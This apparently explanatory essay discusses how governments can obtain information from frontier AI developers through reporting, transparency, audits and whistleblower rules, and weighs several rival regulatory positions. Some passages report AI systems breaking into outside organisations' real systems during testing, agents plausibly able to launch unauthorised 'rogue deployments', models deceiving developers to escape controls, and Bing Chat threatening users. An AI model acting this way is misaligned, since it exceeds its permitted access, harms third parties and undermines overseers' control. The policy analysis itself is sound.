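# Better information for governments and the regulation of frontier AI developers

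## What governments do not know about frontier AI, and the legal means of finding out

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models know a good deal about those models that governments do not, and since 2025 several legislatures have begun to make the companies share some of it. Such rules are called information-gathering authorities, which are legal powers or duties through which a government obtains information from private parties. Bank supervisors, aviation regulators and drug agencies have relied on them for decades. Supporters of the same approach in AI argue that governments will make better decisions about regulating the technology if they learn about it first.

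Most laws identify the companies they cover, called frontier developers, by computing power. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Well-known examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

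### What a developer knows about its own systems

Before a training run starts, a developer has chosen the model's design, data, computing power and training objective. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has several authors from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report these plans only to governments, because the plans are commercially sensitive.

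A developer also knows how its models did on tests. Developers check for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and have people try to provoke a model into misbehaving (red-teaming). They publish some results in a system card, a document that usually accompanies a release, but most of the underlying data stay inside the company.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company also knows who can access the weights and what security measures would stop a thief. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required companies to report this information, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

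Outsiders know least about how a company uses its own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions on the subject, including what share of the company's internal computing goes to models that do privileged work there, whether those models run without human steering for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These are ordinary management facts, but they may not always be readily available. According to the same paper, much of the cost of reporting is likely to come from compiling an inventory of internally used models.

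Finally, governments may not know about incidents involving frontier AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company searched more than 141,000 records and that one of the models was an internal research model. The victims might have noticed an intruder, but Anthropic held the transcripts that tied the break-ins to Claude, and no official could have searched them.

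Reporting rules can only give governments information that developers have, and developers do not know everything about their models. A model may have abilities that its makers have not yet discovered. Once it is on sale, other firms hold much of the data on how it is used. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that this data is held by the businesses that build applications on the model and the cloud companies that host it, and that where a developer has released the weights openly, the hosts may be too many and too small to survey. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, note that technology firms sometimes tell regulators they lack a piece of information, or decline to study their own systems. They conclude that agencies need the power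 to order a company to run a test and hand over the result.

### Information asymmetry, and models that never leave the building

Economists and lawyers call this information asymmetry. The government must decide whether to set safety standards and what they should require, but the company holds most of the evidence. Kolt and colleagues describe an "information deficit" between industry and government, and give as an example the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not cover foundation models, the general-purpose models on which products like ChatGPT are built. This is not the best example, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 publicly in 2020, a year before the European Commission published its draft. The drafters' inattention to public information was at least as much of a problem as their lack of access to private information.

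Governments have little independent evidence about AI models that companies use only internally. When a company releases a product, evidence about it spreads whether or not the company cooperates, because users complain, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model used only by the company's own staff produces no such evidence. Regulators then cannot work out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how the company is using them. In drug regulation, by contrast, they note that a manufacturer must file its trial protocols before testing starts.

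The gap matters more because internal models often aren't just early versions of the public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they haven't been trained to refuse, and internal systems with permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs or changing the company's code. A publicly available model may also do this kind of privileged work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internal models by the tasks they do there, rather than using the usual definition of models available only inside the company. Because companies use these systems to build their successors, what happens internally also affects which models the public gets later, and how soon.

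The companies do disclose some information, so "no signals" is a little strong. Anthropic has said that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, and that it stress-tested the model for 24 hours before putting it into wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But each company chose when and how to disclose this information, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

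For an assessment covering four weeks in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. A government would presumably want to know this, but could not have established it from the companies' public products.

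### The means of finding out

The legal means of getting information from AI companies differ mainly in who can read it. A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish information, while a reporting requirement obliges it to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains why a government might want both. Publication lets academics, campaigners and rival firms examine the material, which adds a great deal of expertise to whatever the state has, but a company cannot publish its trade secrets or security details without harm. A confidential report can include those details, but the agency's own staff may then be the only people able to spot a mistake.

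**Published disclosures.** SB 53 requires large frontier developers to post on their websites a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Outsiders can compare the framework with how public models behave, but they have nothing to compare its statements about internal systems with. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, provided they describe what sort of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

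**Confidential reports.** The same law requires these developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries arrive through a secure portal and are exempt from public-records requests under state law. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them. These officials don't receive the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in the statute that would let officials verify the summaries independently. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this helps only if someone can detect them.

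California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports, so the office may sometimes be able to compare the company's account with another. The definition of an incident covers certain events that kill or injure people, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It would seem to exclude a model that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, if nobody is hurt and there is no such deception. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses too.

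Information requests let officials take the initiative. In late August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests to developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches, one about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Office can fine a company for a false or misleading answer, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. California's officials have no such way to check the answers they receive. Officials making a request still need to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

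**Audits and inspections.** Independent examiners carry out audits of a company's systems and records, while government staff carry out inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, so the officials who receive the information have also seen the plants it describes. AI has nothing as thorough. Six American companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Under the accord behind it, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord may well improve the companies' controls, but it does not by itself give the government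 any information.

METR's exercise was voluntary, so any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. Stein and colleagues worry that when cooperation depends on goodwill, the firms that tell a government most may not be typical of the industry. Legal compulsion addresses both problems, but the government has to know enough to ask for the right information.

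Whistleblower laws forbid companies from punishing staff who disclose certain information. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. An employee's report may go first to the company or to a public authority. An authority can use its other powers to check the employee's account, and an employee may be the only person able to say that an official report was wrong. However, Kwon and Casper point out that this method relies on someone noticing a problem, understanding why a regulator would care and accepting the risk to their career. Winter and Bullock add that an AI model can be dangerous even when nobody has broken a law, and that many existing protections do not cover such cases.

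### Two claims about better information

The case for these powers rests on two claims. The first is that better information makes government more effective. Winter and Bullock treat this as close to common sense and say that legal scholarship also supports it. Kolt and colleagues explain how reporting could help. For example, a report that a model has acquired a new ability in biology reaches government specialists, who can then propose further tests or a targeted rule. Such a report is worth the effort of producing and reading it only if it is true, someone understands it, and it changes what the government does.

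The other claim is that AI companies benefit too. Winter and Bullock argue that if governments wait until an emergency to collect information, inexperienced agencies will handle the companies' secrets less securely, and that a better informed government can be less heavy-handed when it has to act. Charnock and colleagues point to a more immediate benefit. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But the researcher was an invited expert with inside access, and a quarterly summary to a state office is unlikely to reveal similar weaknesses.

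The second claim could fail even if the first is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that keeping a report confidential protects a company from bad publicity but not from a regulator who reads it and finds the company's practices inadequate. They think the company is still better off, because it can fix the problem before it grows. A company facing a fine or a delayed release may disagree.

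## The case for gathering information before deciding how to regulate

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a strategy for governing AI while nobody knows how capable the technology will become. The strategy, which they call radical optionality, aims to preserve a government's ability to choose among several competent responses later. They want governments to gather information, hire experts and prepare legal powers, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. One step in their argument is the claim that better information makes government more effective. Bullock (2026), in a shorter article for the magazine *AI Frontiers*, puts information-gathering authorities "at the top of the list".

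The part of the argument that concerns information runs roughly like this:

1. Government agencies make better decisions when they have better information.
2. Collecting, protecting and interpreting sensitive information about AI is a skill that agencies learn by practice.
3. The skill takes years to build, so an agency that waits for an emergency will start too late.
4. Gathering information costs companies little and barely slows innovation.
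5. Governments should therefore start now, and hold off on substantive rules (limits on what developers may build or release) until it is clear that they need them.

Winter and Bullock don't number these steps, but they list four assumptions behind the strategy: that AI could, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them; that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and that building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years. They say defending the first is beyond the scope of their essay. Someone who rejects it could still accept the five steps, but would have less reason to hurry or to spend heavily.

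Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes a proposal that governments devote an "extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keeping their options open, and agrees with its recommendations. (Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to report.) The proposal's rationale is that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile. But this reasoning would justify almost any harmless measure, so it doesn't help a legislature that can pass only one AI bill this year decide what to put in it.

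The first four steps also support only half of the conclusion, that governments should start gathering information. Holding off on substantive rules needs separate reasons, and Winter and Bullock offer two: governments are bad at predicting technology, and rules are hard to undo. For example, in 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Their AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the governor vetoed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. This is a fair warning, but it also applies to reporting rules, which must define which developers they cover.

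### What a regulator has to know

Bullock writes that agencies "thrive on a diet of information", but Winter and Bullock don't set out the legal scholarship they appeal to for the first premise. The most useful work on this point is probably *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), an article about how regulators get information from industry. It divides what a regulator must know into the problem, its causes, the possible remedies and the consequences of each remedy.

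Examples from road safety show why regulators need information before they decide on a rule. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had to work out how much heat, underinflation, the tyres and the vehicles each contributed. An agency thinking of requiring air bags needs to know how many injuries and deaths they would prevent, whether the extra cost would put people off buying newer, safer cars, and whether the bags could hurt children. Every type of rule requires some information, though the amount varies.

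Coglianese and colleagues quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1982 that the most pressing task for many agencies is "gathering the information needed to write a sensible standard". In Breyer's example of tyres, the highway safety agency needed technical facts to write a performance standard, and the experts who could supply them worked in the industry. Agencies can't always get such facts by doing their own research. When David Kessler ran the Food and Drug Administration, its chemists tested cigarettes hundreds of times for signs that manufacturers had added nicotine. They found nothing useful, and Kessler got much better information from inside the industry.

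This partly supports the first premise. Coglianese and colleagues make a good case that a regulator without this information will struggle to write a sensible rule, but they don't measure whether regulators with more information write better rules. They also note in a footnote that officials who mainly want to protect their turf or their budget need information too. Information helps an agency pursue whatever goals it has, so the public gains only if the agency is trying to serve the public.

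Even a well-informed government may do very little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, presents the history of tobacco mainly as a story of concealment. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. But the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first regulation, two years later, required only a one-line warning on the packet, after the companies lobbied against anything stronger. By then the government knew the most important fact about cigarettes, though not everything the companies knew.

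AI laws collect information unevenly across the four headings. California requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe the risks and what each company does about them, and incident reports may help to explain causes. A legislator could not learn from either what a proposed rule would cost or how developers would respond to it. Coglianese and colleagues think that industry's advantage over government matters most on these two questions, so a government that had read every report might still have to ask the companies about them when writing a rule.

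### Learning by practice

The second and third premises explain why Winter and Bullock think the matter is urgent. They expect an agency that starts in an emergency to be bad at storing reports securely, deciding who should see them and working out what they mean. They add that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers, so it may be too late for a measured response once everyone can see the danger.

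The appeal to practice is also a reply to the objection that information about AI goes out of date quickly. Coglianese and colleagues cite the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, who observed in 1987 that regulators learn about firms only after a delay, by which time the information may be of limited use if the industry is changing fast. A report on a model released in 2026 will probably be of little help in regulating the models of 2028, but if Winter and Bullock are right, the agency will still have the skill it gained from reading the report.

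Both premises are plausible, but Winter and Bullock mostly assert them. They give no example of an agency that learned to handle secrets in this way, or of one that failed for lack of practice. Coglianese and colleagues offer some indirect support, arguing that regulators and firms who deal with each other for years have reason to be honest, because a regulator who discovers a deception can retaliate later. They also cite Breyer's observation that the highway safety agency might never have finished a rule on tyre labelling if the official it put in charge had not had thirty-five years' experience at a tyre company. But the agency hired that skill instead of having to learn it.

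Britain is a harder case for the argument. Its AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Bullock credits it with early successes. Yet *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that Britain had not imposed any reporting duties on developers. The institute had relied on recruitment and partnerships. This may fit Winter and Bullock's view that hiring is the most important part of building capacity. But it suggests that a government can become good at understanding frontier AI without a law that forces companies to report. The advantage of such a law is that the information keeps coming when a company would prefer to stop providing it.

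### What it costs

Winter and Bullock support the fourth premise with the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. When the bureau invited comments, none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. Some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government must keep the information secure.

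Sending the email is easy, but somebody has to produce its contents, which for internal models may mean first compiling the inventory that Charnock and colleagues mention. Bommasani and colleagues argue, in effect, that developers already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes, so sharing it takes considerably less work than creating it. They suggest that governments could reduce the effort further by providing a good filing system and not asking for the same thing twice. Their argument sounds right for test results and security policies. But neither they nor Winter and Bullock estimate the staff hours or money required, which would depend heavily on how much detail officials asked for.

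### Publishing, reporting and then auditing

Winter and Bullock want both published documents and confidential reports, partly because the combination saves the government work. Outsiders can review the published documents while officials concentrate on the confidential reports.

The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the AI Act, is an example of what reporting can add. American state laws require companies to publish a general account of how they manage risk, much like the documents that leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. The code requires a more detailed account and a separate report on how each model complies with that account. Companies must send some of this material to the AI Office.

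Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know. More sensitive commercial information can go to the government instead, provided the government can show that its security is good. They often favour publication, because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have few people to look.

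Coglianese and colleagues also want regulators to gather information both openly and in confidence. A firm may privately tell a regulator awkward things that it would not say in front of its competitors. But American agencies must justify a new rule from a public record, so officials who learn something in confidence must confirm it by more open means before basing a rule on it.

Coglianese and colleagues' article gives Winter and Bullock less support on one point. Coglianese and colleagues think regulators should try informal conversation before formal demands. Firms rarely provide more than a formal demand requires, and an agency new to an industry may not know what to ask. A phone call allows follow-up questions. They still count compulsory reports among a regulator's useful tools, but their reasoning suggests that an agency that receives only written reports will learn slowly.

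Winter and Bullock think the federal government should receive the confidential reports. In their view, state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed technical secrets safely, and a single state could not do much with them anyway. But anyone can read a document published on a company's website, whichever state required it, so they regard state transparency laws as a decent substitute for a federal one, as long as the states ask for much the same things.

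California has not followed this division of labour. Its Office of Emergency Services is entitled to confidential summaries of developers' risk assessments. BIS, by contrast, abandoned its rule, and Winter and Bullock thought the Trump administration was unlikely to replace it. If agencies do learn by practice, a state emergency office is getting the practice that Winter and Bullock wanted a federal agency to have.

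The next step in Winter and Bullock's plan is for independent or government auditors to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. This order makes sense because auditors need a written policy to check, and the earlier rules require companies to write one. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are more burdensome than reports, but think the burden would still be fairly small if the rules protected trade secrets.

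Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on checking developers' reports from the start. Their motto is "trust but verify", and they cite the oil industry as one reason. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly described such forecasts as uncertain or speculative. A government that relied on the company's public statements would have been worse informed than one that ignored them. If AI developers did the same, several years of unaudited reports could lead officials to believe wrongly that they understood the technology.

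### Missing evidence as a reason to act

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, in response to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. In the same year, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues think this demand for evidence is reasonable for some rules but self-defeating for others. For example, a government that refuses to require incident reports until it has evidence of incidents may never get that evidence.

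Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Not knowing much about an ingredient may be a good reason to delay banning it, but it is not a reason to delay requiring the label and may be a reason to require it sooner.

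Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence a government gets by waiting will be biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies that regulation would affect also conduct or fund much of the research on AI. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the disaster of 1986.

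"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen things governments could do to get better evidence. Most would require documentation from developers, who would, for example, register their most advanced systems and document their risk assessments, security measures, computing power use and any shutdown procedures. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen by February 2025. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute, although California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

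Some of these documents would not exist without a legal requirement. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the record in court. This complicates the claim that reporting takes companies little work because they already have the information. If engineers have learned not to write down a risk, reporting it means extra work, but it also tells the government something it could not have found in the company's files.

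This argument needs fewer assumptions than Winter and Bullock's, because it doesn't depend on transformative AI arriving within ten years or on agencies improving with practice. Its weak point is that the two kinds of regulation are hard to separate. One of the fifteen proposals would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. Casper and colleagues want this to push companies towards the industry's best practice. It might well do so, but the rule would then set a standard of conduct as well as gather evidence.

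They also consider the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer if officials read the evidence fairly, but Clark suspects that a determined government could turn a modest power into a much more forceful one.

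By June 2025 the two sides of this dispute had moved close together, at least on reporting. Five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path* worked on the California report, including Bommasani, who was a lead writer. The California report describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, and those that wait may be unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence in the meantime, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

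They are more specific than Winter and Bullock about how the results would be used. A government could check AI products before buying them, judge whether developers' safety practices made further rules unnecessary, and decide which companies most needed investigating. Incident reports might also reveal harms that an existing regulator could deal with under its current powers, without a new AI law. They also cite some evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps. In a 2024 index of how much major developers told the public, the average score was 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use.

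None of these authors specifies how much evidence would justify moving from reporting rules to substantive ones. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will not be enough if serious dangers to the public appear. They also mention if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, but they do not say what the events should be. Without such a list, a government could keep collecting reports for years and never act on them.

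## Three rival positions on what governments should do

Some critics of Winter and Bullock's strategy think governments should leave AI alone unless it does harm, and others think governments should start restricting it before they lose the chance. A third group would leave most of the regulation to private regulators.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for decades that inventors should not need approval before they create something. He calls this permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach. Under permissionless innovation, governments would still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, when somebody uses AI to do harm.

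His case rests partly on history. Thierer (2025), in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, credits America's lead in computing to Congress's decision in the 1990s to let the internet be "born free", and blames Europe's weak technology industry on its habit of regulating first. The comparison is suggestive, but Europe differs from America in many other ways. His essay for the Technology Liberation Front blog, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), relies on the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Companies learn by building something, seeing what goes wrong and building a cheaper and better version, so they can't learn this way if a rule prevents the first version. This argument also concerns information, because trial and error can produce knowledge that nobody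 had before and that no company could therefore have put in a report.

Winter and Bullock concede much of this. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear power so expensive. Thierer also warns that paperwork favours large companies, which can afford to deal with it. That worry is fair for many AI bills, but less so for SB 53, which puts its heavier duties on the largest developers.

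The theory behind this distrust of regulators comes from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. Officials can't gather it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Prices convey it better. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why.

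The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* applies the argument to AI and concludes that neither federal nor state regulators know enough to decide what the technology should become. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee separate two problems that Hayek identified. The first is that knowledge is scattered, which an agency can partly overcome by asking for comments from the people who have it. The second is that some knowledge does not exist yet, such as how companies will respond to a new rule or what somebody will invent next year, and an agency cannot collect it even with reporting requirements.

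Hayek's argument works better against an authority that directs production than against one that only asks for reports. He also accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although choosing them would be difficult. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is close to a scientific question, and a handful of companies hold most of the evidence. Prices will not reveal much of it, because the people a pathogen would kill have no part in the sale of the model. Knowledge of what a safety rule would cost is much more like the knowledge Hayek had in mind, and Coglianese and colleagues thought that regulators were at their greatest disadvantage on costs. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt substantive rules than to doubt reporting. Even for substantive rules, Kiesling and Lee want agencies to act, using pilot programmes,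 expiry dates and regular reviews so that they can correct their mistakes.

Winter and Bullock answer Thierer with the example of nuclear weapons. Even someone who thinks governments regulated nuclear power stations too heavily will not want private individuals to buy warheads. If AI acquires military uses of similar importance, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is likely to do it harshly or badly. So even people who distrust regulators have a reason to want competent ones. This reply depends on AI becoming that powerful, and Winter and Bullock suspect that many of their free-market critics tacitly doubt it will.

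In practice Thierer is closer to them than his slogan suggests. He told the committee that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. He also said new federal rules could include transparency requirements.

He objects mainly to state rules on frontier developers. He wants Congress to override them, presumably including SB 53, because he thinks one or two large states would otherwise set policy for the whole country. Winter and Bullock would also prefer federal rules, but they want Congress to write them before it overrides the state ones. They opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years because it put nothing in their place. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

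### Restricting AI before it is too late

The opposite objection is that knowing about a danger does not stop it. A government might receive an accurate report about a dangerous model too late to do anything about it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this worry. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

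According to Barnett, governments that decided to restrain AI would have to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and check that rival countries were doing the same. He describes fifteen developments that would make this harder, from chip smuggling to public dependence on AI, and rates eleven of them as difficult or almost impossible to reverse.

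The most important is probably the training of a dangerous model, even if the company never releases it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A government that learned of the model only after training would therefore have to monitor far more machines than one that had prevented the training.

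Better algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today. In two years, reaching the same level of ability would take about 11,000 of those chips at the lowest estimate, which officials could probably still find, and fewer than 30 at the highest.

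Barnett adds that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can reliably measure whether a model is capable enough to help build dangerous successors. This is a serious problem for Winter and Bullock, who want to delay substantive rules to keep options open, because if Barnett is right, delay itself closes some of those options. He uses their word, "optionality", to argue for earlier action.

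He still wants governments to have more information. He recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers, and suggests that governments could also interview staff and station inspectors permanently inside companies. This would help governments decide when to intervene, ideally before a company trains a system that can automate AI research. But he admits that existing tests often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A government that relied on such tests might therefore miss a danger even if it received reports on time.

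Barnett says that his proposals fall short of a halt and would cost relatively little today. But some of them go well beyond reporting. He would require new chips to confirm their location before they will work, and would limit small buyers' direct purchases, so that they would rent computing power from large data centres instead. A small company that wanted its own chips might disagree that the cost is small. His plan also depends on chips and training runs remaining the best things to control, and he acknowledges that a new way of building AI could make limits on training obsolete.

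Some people who want strict rules now argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that if democracies restricted research, it would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. Barnett's plan is meant to address this by having rivals inspect one another. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI.

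Finally, Winter and Bullock argue that an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, while California and New York have already passed transparency laws. They therefore urge supporters of restrictions to back reporting rules in the meantime. This is sensible tactical advice, and it is consistent with Barnett's recommendations on reporting, but it doesn't answer his point about timing. If chips and dangerous models spread as quickly as he fears, a government that had only collected reports might be well informed but unable to act.

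### Licensed private regulators

People in the third camp agree that somebody outside the companies should examine frontier AI, but doubt that a government agency is the best choice. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, later updated), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic employee who endorsed Winter and Bullock's recommendations. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

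One position is that the government should choose the outcome and license several regulators, which would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving it. An AI company could switch between them. This approach responds to the difficulty governments have in turning broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough. It also avoids leaving the job to industry, which would let companies settle questions that voters should decide, such as how much risk is acceptable. Each regulator must meet the government's standard to keep its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

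Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with biological weapons. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A panel of experts would grant licences to companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The panel would define "high confidence" and revise its requirements as it saw how the companies performed. The private companies would design and run the tests.

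*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met a private body's safety standards and passed its yearly audit would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A government commission would license and audit the private bodies. If it revoked a body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient bodies.

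Dean Ball gives several reasons to expect private bodies to learn faster than an agency. He thinks governing AI well will require using it, and agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also fail to pay for work that both parties support. For example, it did not give BIS enough money to enforce the export controls on AI chips properly, and the bureau was still using outdated computer systems. Ball also thinks companies would be more open with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use the information against them. Competition law makes companies wary of sharing information directly with one another, so they need an intermediary. An industry body called the Frontier Model Forum already plays this role to some extent.

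These are plausible reasons, but Ball has no measurements to show that private bodies would know more. He accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire capable experts. Hadfield and Clark describe how quickly China produced detailed tests for generative AI. A Chinese standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. This suggests that governments can write technical requirements quickly when they want to, though Hadfield and Clark say nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems.

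Winter and Bullock see advantages in private governance and would support a well-designed bill to create independent verification organisations. Their main reply is that the government would still need a capable office to supervise the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark agree, and say that governments must acquire enough technical expertise to judge the results and make the loss of a licence a realistic threat. The AI company pays its regulator and can switch to another, so regulators have a commercial reason to offer easy tests if officials cannot tell them from rigorous ones.

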